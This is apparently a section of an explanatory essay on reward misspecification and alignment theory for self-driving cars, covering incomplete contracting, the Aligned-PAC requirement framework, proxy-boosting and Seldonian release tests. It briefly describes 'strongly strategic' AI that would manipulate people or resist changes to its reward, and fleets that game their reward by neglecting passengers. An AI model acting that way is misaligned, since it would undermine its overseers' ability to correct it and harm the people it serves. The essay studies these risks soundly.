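Economists and lawyers have long dealt with agents who do what they are paid for rather than what was wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. Nobody can foresee every problem, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. They conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and not simply the result of careless engineering.

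They also use the word "strategic", but more broadly. They call a system weakly strategic whenever its reward differs from what people value, because it will then pursue the reward at the expense of what people value. A strongly strategic system would manipulate people or resist changes to its reward. Every flawed driving reward discussed so far would make a car weakly strategic, whether the car learned in a simulator or on the road.

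Drawing on a result from economics, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to weaken the reward for speed on purpose, because speed is easy to reward and cooperative driving is hard. Suppose that letting another car in takes ten seconds and earns five points on a rough measure of courtesy. If each second saved earns one point, the car never lets anyone in. If each second earns 0.4 points, the ten seconds are worth only four points, so the car lets others in. The lower reward produces better driving even though it reflects the value of time less accurately.

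Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. It assumes that people care about several things that compete for the same resources, and that the reward includes only some of them. If optimisation converges, everything the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. For example, suppose safety, speed, comfort and passengers carried are each worth one point per unit, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best balance is 5 units of each, for a total of 20. A fleet rewarded only for safety, speed and comfort reaches 5.8 units of each and carries no passengers. Its reward rises from 15 to 17.3, but the true total falls from 20 to 17.3.

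The loss is modest here because a fleet can't carry fewer than zero passengers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected quantity can fall far enough and nothing else can make up for it. They also show that people can avoid the loss, at least in theory, by revising the reward at regular intervals as they see its effects.

People also fill the gaps in their contracts by working out what others would condemn. A man paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase because he knows he could lose money, his job or his good name if he broke it. Similarly, a taxi driver paid for safe, smooth and legal driving would not lock the passengers out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that machines will need a similar ability to work out what a community would condemn. They offer this as a research programme, not a method, and admit that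 the norms vary. For example, nobody minds about the vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

### Specifications that stop changing

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, first posted in December 2025, puts the blame on fixity. Any description of human values, whether it is a reward, a set of principles or a model learned from people's preferences, becomes a trap once it stops changing in response to what the system does. The argument combines three older problems from philosophy, and each has a counterpart on the road:

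- Facts about behaviour do not settle what people ought to do. Recordings of drivers rolling through stop signs don't reveal whether they should.
- Some values have no common measure, so any fixed exchange rate between them is arbitrary. A residential street sets a child's safety against everybody's need to get somewhere.
- A system in use changes the situations that its values were meant for. If pedestrians learned that automated cars always stop, they might step out without looking, and "giving way" would no longer mean what it did when engineers defined it.

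Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem runs into another problem. More behavioural data, for example, only records more of the conflict between values. The argument applies less to a tool that has a limited task and people monitoring it, such as a single robotaxi, because a fixed specification is often good enough there. Autonomous systems that change their surroundings need something else, and a fleet of millions of robotaxis begins to fit that description.

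The proposed alternative is an "open specification", in which a system keeps revising both its aims and the concepts behind them through contact with people. Retraining on a schedule would not qualify, since the target stays fixed between updates. Spizzirri concedes that this is a placeholder for a solution. A more specific objection is that a car that revised its idea of safe driving as it went along could never pass the test of watched sequences, because the policy people had approved would no longer be the one in use.

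Scheduled revision looks more practical for driving, where engineers and regulators can change a safe distance or a reward and then test the result. But as the performative models show, every revision that uses data from the fleet gives the fleet's behaviour some influence over the next policy. That influence makes possible the strategic harm that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prevent. Engineers can reduce the risk by choosing new versions on tests that earlier versions could not have affected.

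## Many requirements with thresholds: the 2026 reformulation

In their October 2026 paper, *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose that designers write many specific requirements, train the policy on some of them, and test its alignment by checking whether it also meets others that were not used in training. They no longer try to express the true objective as one reward.

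A requirement consists of a loss ℓ, which measures how badly the policy does in a situation, a distribution *D* of situations, and a threshold τ, the highest average loss the designers will accept. (The paper calls this combination a "proxy".) For example, a car might have to avoid a collision in at least 99 percent of scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. If 𝒯 is the whole population of requirements, each with its own probability, the goal is a policy *h* that minimises

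$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\,\Bigr]$$

This is the probability that the policy fails a requirement picked at random.

The framework is called Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of learning from examples. PAC theory gives the number of examples a learner needs before success on them very probably extends to new examples of the same kind. A cow detector trained on pictures of cows in fields can have this guarantee and still miss a cow standing on sand. Aligned-PAC concerns whether success on some requirements extends to new ones.

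### Why comfort cannot make up for a failed hazard test

The invented figures below compare two policies on three equally weighted requirements. All losses run from 0 to 1.

| Loss | Threshold | Smooth policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from human driving on ordinary roads | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Share of stop signs the car rolls through | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Share of hazard scenes that end in a collision | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
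| **Average loss** | | **0.068** | **0.097** |
| **Requirements failed** | | **1 of 3** | **0 of 3** |

Training on the average loss would favour the smooth policy, because its advantage on ordinary roads is larger than its disadvantage in hazards. Under Aligned-PAC that advantage does not count, because both policies are already below the threshold for ordinary roads. The only difference that counts is that the smooth policy fails the hazard test.

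Hazards also keep their weight however rare they are in traffic, unlike in the two-model imitation example. Giving hazards extra weight in a single reward can make a car crawl everywhere, but with many requirements, such a car would fail the separate requirement for a reasonable speed on ordinary streets.

A drawback of thresholds is that they hide differences between cars on the same side. If the threshold is a 1 percent collision rate in hazards, lowering a car's rate from just below 1 percent to 0.1 percent doesn't count as an improvement, and a car that hits 2 percent of hazards counts the same as one that hits them all. The paper also allows a score that grows with the size of the violation, which distinguishes between cars above the threshold but not between those below it.

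### The misalignment gap

To measure how well success carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which a policy exceeds each threshold and average the results:

$$R(h;\mathcal{Q})=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{Q}}\bigl[r_t(h)-\tau_t\bigr]_+^2,\qquad G(h)=R(h;\mathcal{T})-R(h;\mathcal{T}_{\text{tr}})$$

Here *r_t*(*h*) is the policy's average loss on requirement *t*, and the plus sign means that a requirement the policy meets counts as zero. The misalignment gap *G* is the average over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. Suppose a policy meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.1 on a tenth of the population. Its gap is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. A small gap indicates good performance on the population only if the policy also does well on the training requirements, since a policy that fails training and new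 requirements equally badly has a gap of zero.

Three theorems concern the cost of estimating the gap to within ε:

- Theorem 1 analyses a simple method, which tests the policy on the same number of situations for every requirement. It takes on the order of 1/ε² new requirements and 1/ε³ situations.
- Theorem 2 reduces the number of situations to the order of 1/ε². Most requirements get a quick check with very few situations, and a small number get a long one that corrects the error in the quick checks.
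- Theorem 3 proves that no method can do better than the order of 1/ε² in the worst case, for either requirements or situations.

The simple method needs many situations per requirement because small samples exaggerate violations. A policy whose loss is exactly at a threshold of 0.5 violates nothing, but its average loss over a sample of *k* pass-or-fail situations is sometimes above 0.5 by chance. Samples below the threshold don't offset this, because the score counts them as zero. The average squared excess is therefore 1/(8*k*), and testing more requirements doesn't reduce it.

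These guarantees hold for a network of any size, as long as the engineers fix the policy before testing it. But checking safety this way takes a very large number of samples. At 95 percent confidence and an accuracy of 0.01, Theorem 1 requires about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million situations, and the gap of 0.001 in the example would still be too small to detect. Squaring shrinks small violations so much that exceeding a collision-rate threshold by two percentage points adds only 0.0004. With the sample sizes in the paper's proof, the improved method needs even more situations at this accuracy, about 440 million, and it needs fewer than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

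### What a clean test certifies

Theorem 4 describes a more practical test, which ignores violations smaller than a margin γ. The engineers draw *n* requirements at random, test the policy on *k* fresh situations from each, and accept it only if its average loss in the sample is within the threshold for every requirement. If

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil,\qquad n=\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

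then a policy that exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a share ε of the population passes with a probability of at most δ.

For ε = 0.01, a margin of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the test uses 600 random requirements with 139 situations each, or 83,400 situations in all. With 139 situations, the test detects a violation larger than the margin at least half the time. If more than 1 percent of requirements have such violations, each random requirement has at least a 0.5 percent chance of exposing one, and the chance that all 600 expose none is below 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

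A margin of 0.05 is very generous for collisions, because a car allowed to hit 1 percent of hazards could hit almost 6 percent without counting as a violation. The table shows how quickly the number of situations needed rises as the margin shrinks. Its last column gives the smaller number that is enough when each situation is either passed or failed and the threshold is zero, so that a single collision fails the requirement.

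| Margin γ | Situations per requirement | Total for 600 requirements | Situations per requirement, zero threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 139 | 83,400 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 3,466 | 2.1 million | 69 |
| 0.001 | 346,574 | 208 million | 693 |

Zero thresholds therefore suit collisions well. Concentrating on hazards also makes the margin more tolerable, because the margin applies to each encounter with a hazard, not to each hour of driving. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 hours and the car fails to avoid it once in a thousand times, it crashes from that cause once in 100 million hours. Engineers still have to know how often the hazard occurs, as they do with importance sampling.

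The test can also reject good policies. Suppose every requirement allows a 10 percent failure rate and the policy fails each one in only 5 percent of situations. In a sample of 139 situations, its failure rate will exceed 10 percent by chance on about one requirement in a hundred. It would typically fail six of the 600 requirements and pass them all only about 0.2 percent of the time. Testing more situations per requirement would prevent this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their certificate limits only false acceptance.

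A more serious problem is that the small share of requirements a policy is allowed to fail can include one where failure is fatal. Suppose the population consists of 1,000 equally weighted kinds of hazard, each of which comes up once in 100,000 hours of driving. A policy handles 999 of them perfectly and always crashes in the other one. It fails 0.1 percent of requirements, within the 1 percent limit, and passes the test 55 percent of the time because the 600 random draws often miss the one bad hazard. On the road it would crash once every 100,000 hours. If those crashes were fatal, its death rate would be 30 times the American rate in 2025.

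Designers who can list all 1,000 hazards should test every one instead of a random sample. They could also make certain requirements mandatory, whatever a policy's overall score. Either remedy brings back a fixed list of safety conditions for the most dangerous cases, and the random sample then covers the rest.

### Proxy-boosting

These tests need a policy to test. Minimising the average loss would let comfort make up for collisions again. The pass-or-fail score gives gradient methods nothing to follow, since a tiny change to the policy usually changes no result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore propose proxy-boosting, which repeats ordinary training with different weights:

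1. Give all *n* training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to make the weighted average loss as small as possible.
3. Test the model on fresh situations from each requirement, and record how far its loss is above or below the threshold.
4. Multiply the weight of each requirement by exp(η × (loss − threshold)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, for *B* rounds in total.
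6. At the start of each drive, pick one of the *B* models at random.

For example, suppose there are two requirements and η is 0.05. The first model is 0.1 below the threshold for comfort and 0.3 above the one for hazards. The weight on hazards then rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. If the same results continued for 100 rounds, the weight would reach 88 percent, so later models would be trained mainly to avoid hazards. The multiplier in Lagrangian training rises similarly while a cost is above its limit.

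Theorem 5 gives conditions under which this works. Some single policy must meet practically every requirement with at least γ to spare, and every training run must come within ξ of the lowest possible weighted loss. Let ρ = γ − ξ, which has to be positive. With one fresh situation per requirement in each round and η = ρ/2, it is enough to run

$$B\ \ge\ \frac{32\,\ln\bigl((n+1)/\delta\bigr)}{\rho^2}$$

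rounds. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the random mixture of models then meets every training requirement with at least ρ/4 to spare.

For 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 24,400 rounds, each of which requires a trained model. If each round took as much time and computing as training GIGAFLOW's policy, the rounds would cost about $195 million in total and, because each needs the results of the one before, take more than 600 years. Engineers could save most of this time and money by starting each round from the previous model. Testing seven situations per requirement in each round, instead of one, would also reduce the number of rounds to about 3,700 for the same result, according to the paper's more general bound.

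The theorem doesn't suit strict safety thresholds. Losses cannot be negative, so a policy's loss can be 0.1 below a threshold only if that threshold is at least 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, every requirement about collisions would have to allow collisions in at least 10 percent of its situations. A threshold of 0.001 would limit ρ to 0.001 and raise the number of rounds to more than 240 million. The theorem cannot apply to zero thresholds, which made testing easier. Designers could use a loss that counts near misses as well as collisions, and so takes larger values, but they would then need to know how near misses relate to collisions.

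The guarantee also covers only the mixture as a whole, so a single model in it can still violate a threshold. If one model in 25 always hits a certain hazard and the others never do, the mixture hits it 4 percent of the time. That satisfies a threshold of 5 percent but doesn't protect a passenger whose car picks the bad model.

### Two predecessors

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name precedents for much of this. The closest precedent for a single requirement is Chamon and Ribeiro's *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), in which they train a model to minimise one main loss while keeping several others below fixed limits. Each of these losses can be measured on its own distribution of situations. They prove that learning with such constraints needs essentially no more examples than learning without them. In practice, though, it can be hard with neural networks to find a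 model that meets all the limits, let alone the best one.

Their framework keeps a main loss, so training still rewards better driving after the car meets its safety limits. It also allows limits that apply to every situation instead of the average, though the guarantee for these may leave out a small share of situations. It provides one model instead of a random mixture. But its list of constraints is fixed, so it has no counterpart to the misalignment gap. Aligned-PAC also considers requirements that were not on the list.

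The Seldonian framework, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, concerns when to release a new model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, ask the user to define a measure *g* of bad behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. An algorithm *a*, trained on data *D*, then has to satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

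The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a promising model and the rest to test that model. If the test doesn't provide enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using a policy to decide how much insulin to inject before meals. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A car company could follow the same rule by keeping its current policy until a test on separate data shows that the new one is no more dangerous. The evidence for Aligned-PAC is weaker so far, because the 2026 paper reports no experiments.

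Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not deal with bad behaviour that the user never considered. Aligned-PAC goes a little further because it tests requirements that the learner has not seen, but somebody still has to include those requirements in the population.

### Who chooses the requirements

All the theorems are relative to that population of requirements. If it contains 10,000 variations on lane keeping and nothing about letting passengers out, the locked-door fleet could pass every test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua admit that near-duplicate requirements can leave important parts of the task uncovered, and that the probabilities determine how much each requirement matters. They leave the choice of requirements and probabilities as an open problem.

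They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements from a description of what people want, and look for missing ones by studying how models fail. But the agent might have the same blind spots as the policy it tests. The theorems also assume a fixed population, so they don't cover an agent that adapts to the policy, such as Mobileye's Meteor.

People also disagree about what to require. Cyclists, lorry drivers and parents would weight the requirements differently. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, studies collective decisions based on a random sample of people and issues. Statistical learning theory can show how well such a sample represents the population, much as it does for requirements. But Qiu also proves impossibility theorems similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule based on rankings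 can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Sampling more people therefore doesn't settle how to combine their opinions.

Requirements can conflict even when one person writes them all. On a residential street lined with parked cars, one requirement might be that the car can always stop for a child and another that it keeps up with traffic. Theorem 5 assumes there are no such conflicts, since it requires a single policy that meets practically all the requirements with room to spare. Without that assumption, failing as few requirements as possible is still a sensible goal, but the policy will fail whichever of the two has the lower probability. The trade-off between safety and progress, which was hard to write into a reward, then depends on the probabilities that designers give to the requirements.

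Proxy-boosting could at least help expose a conflict between requirements. If even the best possible model exceeds the thresholds on average under some set of weights, no policy can meet them all. But engineers would rarely know that they had the best possible model, so they could mistake poor training for a real conflict.

### How many requirements a learner needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main open question is how many training requirements a policy must meet before it is likely to meet new ones. They call this the "proxy complexity" of learning. Theorem 5 covers only the training requirements. Theorem 4 can show that a finished policy generalises, but not how to produce such a policy.

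A simple bound is available if there are only finitely many possible policies and engineers know each policy's average losses exactly. A policy that fails more than a share ε of requirements passes *n* random ones with a probability of at most *e*^(−ε*n*). If there are *M* possible policies, the probability that any such bad policy passes all *n* is at most *M* times that, so it is enough to have

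$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16,000,000) possible settings. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.1 billion training requirements, compared with 600 to test a single finished policy. Real networks usually generalise far better than such bounds suggest, so learning could still succeed with fewer requirements, but existing theory can't guarantee it.

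Optimisation researchers have studied a similar question using the scenario approach, which the 2026 paper does not cite. They sample constraints, find a decision that satisfies them all, and bound the probability that it breaks a new one. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) looks for conditions under which this probability becomes small as the sample grows. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the approach to policies learned in sampled environments. The guarantees are strongest for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) explains that in convex problems at most *d* of the sampled constraints determine the best decision, where *d* is the number of quantities to choose. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem with millions of quantities to choose.

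The self-play experiments provide some indirect evidence, since training on more maps greatly reduced collisions. But maps differ from one another less than requirements do, so learning to drive on many street layouts may not teach a car to pull over for an ambulance.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026), which presents an economic model, also suggests that the answer depends on the learner. In the model, a principal can train an agent in some situations and hopes that the agent's preferences will change in the others too. The best training usually overcorrects. For a car, that could mean teaching it to leave more room than necessary in the trained scenes so that it leaves enough elsewhere. But if the agent's preferences could take any form, training in some situations has no value in the others. A useful theorem about proxy complexity would likewise have to assume something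 about how networks generalise. By early December 2026, nobody had published a reply to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua that proposed such an assumption or tested their framework on a driving policy.
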